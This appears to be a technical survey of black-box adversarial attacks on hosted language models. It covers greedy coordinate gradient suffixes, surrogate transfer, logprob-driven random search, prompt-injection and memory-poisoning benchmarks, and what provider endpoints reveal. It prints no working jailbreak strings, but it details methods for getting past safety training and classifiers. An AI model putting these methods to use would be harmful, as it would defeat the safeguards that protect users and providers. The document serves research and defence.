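# Adversarial attacks on language models through remote APIs: hidden gradients, limited output and query budgets

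## What a hosted endpoint reveals and what it hides

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model produce output its developer tried to prevent. Much of the research on these attacks assumes the attacker has a copy of the model and can inspect its workings and compute how each change to the input would shift the output. Almost nobody outside the companies that make the strongest commercial models has this access to them. An outsider sends a prompt to an endpoint, the network address where a provider accepts prompts and returns a model's output, and gets back text and a few accompanying numbers. The weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, stay on the provider's servers.

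Attackers using a hosted endpoint can only try inputs and observe the outputs. Their success depends partly on details that look minor in the provider's documentation, such as whether the API returns token probabilities with a reply and whether the caller can write the reply's first words.

### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

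$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The system picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

If a model's vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logprob of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so the logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They are one unit apart, as the logits are, because taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. Anyone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows all the logits up to that constant.

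A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from producing some particular output. For an attacker who would like the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to follow the prompt $x$, the usual choice is the sum of their logprobs with the sign reversed:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the output has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 2.30. A change to the prompt that doubles the second probability lowers the loss to 1.61, so the attacker knows the change helped even though the model still does not produce the output. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each number in the model's input, and it shows which small changes would lower the loss fastest. Anyone with the weights can compute the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, which takes a similar amount of computation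 to running the model.

Developers use safety training, a further round of training with examples and feedback, to teach models to refuse certain kinds of requests. A jailbreak is an input that a user enters to get the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model follows them when it reads the text while working for someone else, who is often the victim. The attacker may get no feedback, because they may never see what the model did with the planted text.

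### One request, from prompt to reply

In addition to safety training, many providers run separate classifiers, usually smaller models, that read the incoming prompt and the outgoing reply. The target model includes both the main model and these classifiers, because an attacker at an endpoint has to get past all of them at once.

The model receives a system prompt, which contains instructions and context that set its role, before the caller's text. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main endpoint, lists the system prompt as a field that the developer fills in, so a developer who calls the endpoint directly knows what it contains. Someone who uses that developer's chatbot normally does not see the system prompt, and neither the user nor the developer sees any text that the provider may add.

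The input classifier checks the prompt next. If it flags the prompt, the model may never run, and the caller gets an error, a stock refusal or an empty reply. Providers normally don't reveal the classifier's score or the threshold at which it blocks. Google returns somewhat more for its Gemini models. Dejan's *Prompt Engineer’s Guide to Gemini Schemas*, a third-party guide, lists safety ratings for each candidate reply and a separate field of feedback on the prompt.

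At each generation step, the model computes a logit for every vocabulary entry, but the endpoint returns either no logprobs or logprobs for only a few entries. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. The provider decides whether the caller gets all of that text, a summary or nothing.

An output classifier may check a reply after it is finished or while it streams to the caller. If it blocks a reply mid-stream, the caller may already have the beginning. Anthropic's reference page describes how a developer can retry a request after a refusal cuts off a reply partway. A developer can also have declined requests sent automatically to another model, so anyone measuring attacks has to watch for replies from a model other than the one requested.

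The caller receives a small set of fields. Anthropic's sample response contains the text, the model's name, the reason generation stopped, details of any refusal and counts of the tokens used, including thinking tokens. Some checks run outside the path that returns the response. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* describes asynchronous monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, so a reply can go out before the monitoring has finished.

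A refusal is hard to interpret from outside. A refusal from the model itself can arrive as ordinary text, while a block by a separate classifier may show up as an error or a special stop reason. If a provider makes the two look alike, attackers cannot tell which layer stopped them.

### Four levels of access

What an attacker can compute depends on what one query returns, and it is convenient to distinguish four levels.

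| Access | What one query returns | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, and the gradient of any loss the attacker defines | A model whose weights anyone can download |
| Score access | The generated text and numbers such as logprobs, often only for the chosen token and a few alternatives | An endpoint with logprobs switched on |
| Text-only access | The generated text | An endpoint that returns replies without logprobs |
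| Decision-only access | One useful bit, such as blocked or not blocked | A filter that only accepts or rejects |

Each level of access includes the ones below it, since an attacker can always ignore the extra information. The level depends more on the endpoint and its settings than on the model. For example, a company can publish a model's weights and also serve the same model through an endpoint that returns only text.

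With text-only access, a 300-word reply can give the attacker a lot of information, but it contains no score that a search method could raise or lower. A judge, which can be a person, classifier or language model, therefore has to decide whether the reply counts as a successful attack. While every failed attempt returns the same stock refusal, the attacker learns only that the attempt failed, so text-only access provides no more information than decision-only access.

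### Where the levels come from

Researchers who attacked image classifiers worked out most of this between 2016 and 2018. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but the classifier labels it wrongly. Such pictures are easy to compute by following the gradient if the attacker has the weights. The researchers studied how to find them without the weights.

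One answer was to build a replacement. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by a company called MetaMind, whose endpoint returned a label for each picture and no probabilities. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, collected the labels and trained a surrogate model on them (they called it a substitute). A surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target for part of the work. Here it also helped to choose the next pictures to send. For each picture $x$ they made a new one,

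$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big)$$

where $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the endpoint had returned, $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ lists how strongly the surrogate's output for that label reacts to each pixel, sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The new pictures fall where the surrogate's answer is changing, which is where it most needs correcting. Each round doubled the collection, and six rounds gave 6,400 pictures.

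The resulting surrogate read only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's hosted classifier still misread 78.72% of the adversarial examples the team computed on this surrogate. A second surrogate, which started from 150 images from a standard test set, reached 81.20% accuracy, and MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the examples made with it. These figures allow each pixel to shift by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a large change, although people could still read the digits. Transfer, which means using an input optimised on a surrogate against a target, evidently did not require a faithful copy of the target. In a further test on traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three surrogates transferred at least as well as those from the others. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also from 2016, extended the method to other kinds of classifier and reported that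 neural networks and logistic regression could stand in for every kind studied except decision trees.

If the endpoint returns probabilities, an attacker can do without a surrogate and measure the slopes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with zeroth-order optimisation, a family of methods that use only the values of a function and never its derivatives. Raise one pixel by a small amount $h$, lower it by the same amount, and compare:

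$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change in pixel $i$ alone. Suppose $h$ is 0.01 and the probability of the label the attacker would like to see is 0.304 with the pixel raised and 0.298 with it lowered. The slope is then about 0.3, and the pixel should go up. The trouble is the number of pixels. Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time, takes pictures with 268,203 input values, so one complete gradient costs 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this by updating a few pixels at a time and trying the important ones first.

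A cheaper estimate moves all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added random noise to the whole picture many times over and weighted each noise pattern by the score it produced:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x + \sigma \delta_i)$$

Each $\delta_i$ is a random pattern, $\sigma$ sets its strength and $n$ is the number of queries. The average shifts towards patterns that raise the score, and using the patterns in mirrored pairs cancels some of the noise. Against Inception-v3, this method produced a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, about a forty-sixth of the number needed to compute one complete gradient pixel by pixel.

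The same team then removed information step by step, and their figures show how much each piece of output helps an attacker. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The target label would not normally be the top one for the original picture, so the attack starts with a picture that belongs to the target class and gradually blends in the original while keeping the target label on top. The median number of queries rose to 49,624, and the success rate fell to 93.6%. In the label-only setting, the attacker doesn't see the probability either, so they send many noisy copies of a picture and count how many keep the target label. If 40 out of 50 copies keep it for one picture and 45 out of 50 for another, the second picture lies further inside the target region. With this count in place of the missing probability, the attack needed a median of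 2.7 million queries and succeeded 90% of the time.

Hiding all probabilities but one multiplied the number of queries by about four, and hiding the last one multiplied it again by more than fifty. The label-only result comes from 100 pictures instead of 1,000, and the experiments ran on the researchers' own copy of the classifier, without the quotas of a commercial service. But Ilyas and colleagues also carried out an attack aimed at a chosen label on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial endpoint that returned at most ten labels, with scores whose meaning was not explained. They noted that Clarifai, another image service, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost roughly $6,500 for one picture.

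Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already shown that a classifier's final decision alone can be enough to attack it. Their Boundary Attack starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be random noise. It proposes a small random step that brings the picture closer to the original and keeps the step only if the classifier is still wrong. Against the ResNet-50 network, the attack used 1.2 million queries on average and no gradients. Carlini and Wagner's strong gradient attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward ones, and DeepFool, a quicker gradient method, used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. All three attacks changed the pictures by similar amounts, so the attack needed far more queries without the gradient, but its result was no worse. An attacker needs fewer than 1.2 million queries, though, because the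 changes became nearly invisible long before the search converged.

Brendel and colleagues also used the attack against defensive distillation. This defence divides a network's logits by a number $T$ greater than 1 during training, which softens the softmax, and removes the division afterwards. The probabilities end up so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. In early tests, the success rate of gradient attacks dropped from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, found adversarial changes of about the same size on protected and unprotected networks. The defence had removed the gradient signal without fixing the network's errors, and the same may be true of an endpoint that withholds its gradients.

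*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) still separates score-based from decision-based attacks by whether the model returns a confidence or a label, and it calls the decision-based setting the hardest and most practical. Attacks also need fewer queries than they used to. Earlier methods spent many queries finding exactly where a label flips along each direction, whereas *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance. If only one flips the label, that direction is better, so there is no need to find the exact boundary.

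The ordering of the levels carries over to language models, but the query counts do not. An attacker can change a pixel by a hundredth but has to replace a token whole, so following a slope is not as simple as it is with images. An image classifier also returns one label from a known list, while a language model returns text that somebody has to judge.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return in late 2026

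OpenAI's most capable models no longer return logprobs. In its guide to GPT-6, as of 25 November 2026, OpenAI tells developers to remove all logprob settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is `none`, which turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer `none`, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and the guide implies that they still return logprobs when reasoning is off. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

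Anthropic's endpoint returns no logprobs. As of 29 November 2026, its reference page shows a response with thirteen top-level fields, none of them for logprobs.

Google has exposed more, though the evidence is older. On 16 July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, could return logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user posted a response whose first token has a logprob of −0.00019, or a probability of 99.98%. By June 2026 another user had complained, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer interface seemed to lack the setting, though this is one developer's observation and not a statement of policy. Even where logprobs remain available, an endpoint normally returns only the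 top few, and an attacker may have to recover the rest indirectly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, as of June 2026, says that callers of these two models never receive the raw chain of thought. The field for it is empty by default, but developers can request a readable summary. OpenAI's developer reference, as of July 2026, lists a summary option among the reasoning settings. As of June 2026, Google let developers turn on thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later models. *Gemini の思考*, a page in Google's Japanese documentation, described these summaries in July 2025 as a synthesised version of the raw thoughts. The summary an attacker reads may leave out the passage where the model decided to refuse.

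Some endpoints let the caller write the start of the reply, a feature called prefill. Prefill concerns input, so it is separate from the four levels. It matters for security because a model continues from the text before it, even text it did not write. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill for enforcing a format or skipping a preamble. Anthropic has since removed the feature from its newer models. The software company Agno noted on 2 April 2026, in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that a request with prefill returns an error, and Anthropic gave the same notice for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The reference page of 29 November 2026 allows one narrow exception. After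 a refusal, a retry on a fallback model may include the partial text that the first model produced, which the caller did not choose.

OpenAI's GPT-6 guide of 25 November 2026 does not describe a prefill option, though OpenAI's interface could still offer one elsewhere. Google's documents on logprobs and thought summaries do not establish whether Gemini has one.

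## Why gradient attacks cannot run through an endpoint, and when their results transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard white-box attack on language models. GCG adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually reads as nonsense, to a request the model would refuse, and changes the suffix one token at a time until the model complies. It requires the model's weights, so attackers can't run it on a model they reach only through an endpoint. They can still run it on another model and send the finished suffix to the endpoint, which worked surprisingly often in 2023.

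### How GCG searches

GCG minimises the loss from the previous section, the negative log-probability of a chosen output, which here is the opening of a compliant reply. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening because a request has many possible answers, and a full answer to one request can't serve as the target for another. A model that has begun a compliant reply also tends to continue it. They had the opening restate the request because a suffix could otherwise make an agreeable first word more likely just by changing the subject.

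GCG gets a slope for whole tokens by writing each one as a list with one number per vocabulary entry, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the token's own entry. The model turns this list into a vector by multiplying it with a table, and everything after that is smooth arithmetic. The loss therefore has a slope for every entry in the list, although only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. If $g_{i,v}$ is the slope for vocabulary entry $v$ at position $i$, then replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly

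$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A is currently in the position, and the slopes are 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.1 for D. Subtracting A's slope from each of the others gives predicted changes in the loss of −0.7 for B, −0.1 for C and −0.3 for D, so B looks best. These predictions can be wrong because a slope describes the effect of a tiny step, while swapping a token is a large one. Running the model on the actual text might show that B raises the loss by 0.1 and D lowers it by 0.2.

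For this reason GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. At each step it keeps the best-ranked tokens for every position, picks some of these swaps at random, runs each one through the model and adopts the one with the lowest loss. An older method, AutoPrompt, does nearly the same but chooses one position before each step. GCG's wider search worked better in a test that required the model to output an exact harmful string. It succeeded with 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 57% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues also trained a single suffix on 25 requests at once. On 100 new requests, it worked for 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

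### What the gradient saves

A 20-token suffix and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow 1,000,000 single-token swaps. Testing them all takes a million forward passes per search step, whereas one backward pass is enough to rank them approximately.

In their standard run, Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, which gave 5,120 swaps, and tested 512 of them per step. Over 500 steps, testing candidates took 256,000 forward passes, and computing the gradients took another 500 forward and backward passes. Checking every possible swap at every step would take 500 million. A universal suffix takes more passes because each candidate must be tested on every request and every model in the training set. With 25 requests and two models, the total could reach 12.8 million forward passes, though GCG needs fewer because it adds the requests one by one.

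These figures make the gradient look more valuable than it is. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) calls it "a rather weak signal" and notes that GCG therefore has to combine it with greedy search. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, measured how much the gradient helps by replacing the shortlist with random token swaps. They kept everything else comparable, with the same suffix length, one final attempt per request and about 250,000 evaluations on Llama 2. Random search succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5). Random search doesn't need to test all million swaps because a random sample contains enough good ones.

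So an attacker at an endpoint can manage without the gradient, but still needs about 256,000 exact loss values. These are easy to compute on the attacker's own hardware, but at one target call per second, collecting them takes about three days for a single request.

The probability of the attacker's chosen opening for the reply is also hard to get through an endpoint. Someone with the weights can feed in that opening and compute its probability, however low. But an endpoint with score access normally returns logprobs for the reply the model actually wrote, which at the start of an attack is a refusal.

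### Why an input can carry over to another model

Transfer moves nearly all of the cost to the surrogate. The attacker does the 256,000 passes there and then spends one target call per request, or a handful if there are several suffixes to try. (Attackers can also let a surrogate propose swaps and check them against the target, which needs more target calls.)

It is not obvious that this should work, since the surrogate and the target have different weights. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a small model of why it can. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and computes its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates, and its last layer compensates:

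$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first output moves by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best choice against the first network, the effect on the second is on average zero, and its typical size is a fraction $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original effect. For $H = 4096$ that is about 1.2%.

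Their experiments support this. Soft prompts, sequences of freely chosen vectors fed in where token vectors would go, worked on the models they were made for but almost never on others of the same width. Text suffixes did transfer, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues computed each suffix on two of 16 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, and tested it on the other 14 without any picture. A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one model and never on another.

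The proof applies only to networks that compute the same function, and two chat models do not. It explains why attackers should transfer text, but not how similar two models must be for the transfer to work.

### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open chat models, and sent them to five commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

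| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figures people usually quote are in the bottom row, which allows more attempts than the others. For the GPT and Claude models, these figures are ASR@4, the share of requests for which at least one of four calls to the target succeeded. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each input, so the 66% figure is based on up to 32 calls per request.

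GPT-3.5 may also have been an unusually easy target, because the surrogate Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies and was therefore in part a copy of it. No surrogate had been trained on Claude 2's replies. Zou and colleagues pointed out the link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates would rise.

Transfer also failed when Hayase and colleagues repeated the test with exact harmful strings. In pure transfer, suffixes from Vicuna models produced none of the strings on another size of Vicuna, on Mistral 7B or on Gemma 2 2B, while an attack run on Vicuna-7B itself produced 79.1% of them. Getting a model to stop refusing is evidently a much looser goal than getting it to write one particular sentence, and only attacks with the looser goal transferred.

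### What differs between surrogate and target

Model families use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. GCG chooses a list of tokens, but the endpoint receives text and cuts it up again. If the surrogate splits "unhappily" into "un" and "happily" and the target splits it into "unh", "app" and "ily", the target processes a sequence the search never tested. GCG also can't easily train on several families at once, because it adds the models' gradients together, and these only line up when the vocabularies match. Random search doesn't have this problem, since each model can score the same text with its own tokenizer. When Nurlanov and colleagues added models with other tokenizers to their set of surrogates, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%. They credit the variety of tokenizers, although new surrogates also bring different safety training.

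Chat models also receive the user's text in a format with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 and found that they act largely through these tokens. When the researchers cut the connections from the suffix to these tokens, jailbreaks that had worked began to fail. A target with another format gives the suffix different tokens to act on, which could plausibly weaken transfer, though the researchers did not test the suffixes with other formats.

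For safety training there is more direct evidence. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, or 10,000 per model. They then used the refusal direction, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushes the model back along that direction:

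$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, v \rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v \rangle$$

where $v$ is the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activity on request $i$ alone and $a_{ij}$ the activity once suffix $j$ follows it. If the first product is 8 and the second is 3, the push is 5.

This push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on requests it was not made for. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation. The push also predicted which suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Qwen, the model with weaker safety training, rarely worked on Llama 3.2, so there were too few successes to analyse in that direction.

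A natural reading is that a suffix that overcomes strong safety training also overcomes weak training, but not necessarily the reverse. Two papers are consistent with this. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes from LLaMA-3-8B transferred better than those from the other two source models it tested, and *SoK* (2026), a survey that compares many attacks, concludes that weakly aligned models are the most exposed. Attackers targeting a commercial endpoint will often have to transfer suffixes in the harder direction, from an open model with weaker safeguards to a target with stronger ones.

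The surrogate doesn't include the classifiers added around the target model, so the search doesn't optimize for text that gets past them. If a suffix works on the main model 30% of the time and an input classifier lets 10% of such prompts through, only 3% of attempts succeed, assuming the two are independent. Zou and colleagues suspected a filter of this kind in 2023, when Claude's chat interface often blocked their prompts before the model had written anything. They didn't expect such filters to hold up against an attacker who targets the filter and the model together.

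### Transfer to recent models

For newer commercial models, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has the clearest test of GCG. The researchers used Qwen3-4B to compute prompt injection suffixes, then sent them unchanged to seven other models. They made some suffixes for a single task and others for many tasks, and counted only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B.

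| Target | Single-task suffix | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

A good part of the effect carries over within the Qwen family, but very little does outside it. The figures can't isolate the cause of this gap, because models in one family tend to share a tokenizer, a chat format and much of their training.

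Papers still report higher success rates, mostly against older models, but a rate of 80% on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a model from 2026. *TAO-Attack* (2026) presents an improved version of GCG, whose universal suffix, optimized on Vicuna-7B, reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Nurlanov and colleagues tried up to 20 suffixes per request and reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo.

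Attacks in ordinary language transfer better than nonsense suffixes, but they also succeed less often on new models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 invented conversations that had fully succeeded against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word on closed models. The average success rates fell to 16.2% and 6.2% on two Claude models. The most transferable attack in *SoK* succeeded about 43% of the time, averaged over targets.

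*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports much higher rates for an attack that relies on the prompt's layout. Other researchers had described the attack on OpenAI's models, and here it worked on 80.0% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 89.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 3.4% and 0% without it. Each figure rests on about 30 requests, so the true rate for Flash-Lite could plausibly be between 63% and 91%. This evidence of transfer is also slightly different in kind, because people designed the method rather than using a search to fit it to one model's weights.

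Whether an attack transfers between two models from the same company can depend on the software around them. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them on GPT-5. When the agent looked up stored text by similarity, the success rate fell from 80% to 70%. When it used Mem0, a separate memory tool, the rate fell from 85% to zero. The researchers think Mem0 requires more exact formatting, which would have to be tuned again for GPT-5.

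### Shared representations or overfitting

One explanation of transfer is that models come to represent text in similar ways and so share the same weaknesses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models with 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampling ten replies to each. To compare two models, the paper took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each model, linked every prompt to the 100 others that the model represents most similarly. The models' similarity is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each model had 100 links in total and they shared 50, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

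No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so similarity seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. However, Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which hides the kind of asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen.

They then raised the similarity deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than the correlation. They trained a student model on another model's replies to harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked more often on the teacher. This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, though with open models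 in place of Claude and GPT-4. However, the gains in transfer did not consistently track the gains in similarity, and training on a model's replies passes on its habits of wording as well as its representations.

The other explanation covers failed transfer, which *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) blames on dependence on quirks that only the surrogate has. A long search on one surrogate will exploit such quirks. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in their own runs, where success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens did best on Llama 2 itself, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens did better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. When moved to Qwen3-32B, the single-task suffixes kept about 40% of their success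 rate and the universal ones about 76%, as one would expect if training on many tasks makes suffixes depend less on one model's quirks.

The two explanations are compatible, since similarity between models helps to predict which pairs of models will allow transfer, while overfitting helps to predict which suffixes will transfer. *SALSA* (2026) leans towards shared structure as the explanation, because a generator trained on suffixes from three open model families produced working suffixes for models outside those families. In the same tests, however, a rival generator's success on GPT-4o depended heavily on which models its training suffixes came from.

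The student experiment is the more worrying result for a provider because it needed only text access and harmless requests, which the model would not refuse. Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training alone can't prevent this kind of attack and recommend separate classifiers. Training a student on harmless replies gives an attacker no information about a classifier that those replies never triggered.

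## Searching with returned probabilities

An attacker who relies on transfer searches only on a surrogate model and finds out at the end whether the result works on the target. If the endpoint returns logprobs, the attacker can measure progress on the target during the search, even while every reply is still a refusal.

### Why slopes don't work on tokens

With images, an attacker can compute a finite-difference estimate of a slope by raising and lowering a pixel by a small step $h$ and dividing the difference between the two scores by $2h$. Text allows no such small step, because the attacker has to replace whole tokens. Token IDs are only labels, so token 501 need not resemble token 500. The model converts tokens into vectors, which could change by small amounts, but an endpoint accepts only text.

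Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, searched among vectors and replaced each one with the nearest token before every query. This rounding makes finite differences useless. Suppose three tokens lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the search is at 0.8. With a step of $h = 0.1$, it compares 0.7 and 0.9, which both round to the token at 1, so the estimated slope is zero. At 0.5, the two queries round to different tokens, and the estimate is the difference between their scores divided by 0.2. Halving $h$ would double this estimate, so its size depends mainly on the choice of $h$.

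For this reason Maus and colleagues used methods that need only the scores. One changes about a tenth of the numbers at random, tries several versions and keeps the best. The other, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next point. Their main targets were image generators, and they allowed 5,000 to 10,000 trial prompts per attempt to find a prompt of only four tokens.

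### Random local search

Swapping tokens directly, without the vectors, is simpler. Random local search changes one token at random, queries the model for the new score and keeps the change if the score went up.

For example, suppose a string has three symbols, each A, B, C or D. A hidden rule gives each symbol points that depend on the symbol and its position, and a query returns only the total.

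| Symbol | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The search starts at ABC, which scores 0. It keeps ADC, which scores 3, and then BDC, which scores 4. It rejects BAC, which scores only 3, and returns to BDC. From there it moves to BDB, which scores 7, and then to CDB, which scores 9, the maximum.

This run was lucky. Each proposal has a 1 in 9 chance of putting the best symbol in a given position, and the search never removes it once it is there. Starting from ABC, the search needs 16.5 proposals on average to get all three positions right. Someone who learned only whether each guess was the best string would need 32.5 guesses on average, so the scores save little when there are only 64 strings. With ten positions and ten symbols, there are 10 billion strings. Random local search then needs about 264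 proposals on average if every symbol starts wrong, while guessing without scores takes about 5 billion.

The saving is this large because every position contributes separately to the score. If the symbols interact, the search can get stuck. Suppose AA scores 2, AB and BA score 1, and BB scores 3. From AA, either single swap lowers the score, so the search never reaches BB. Changing several symbols at once or restarting from another string would help.

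In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) changed a few neighbouring tokens of a suffix at a time and kept each change that raised the logprob of one agreeable word at the start of the reply. The search could run for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts, though one was usually enough. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests against GPT-4o.

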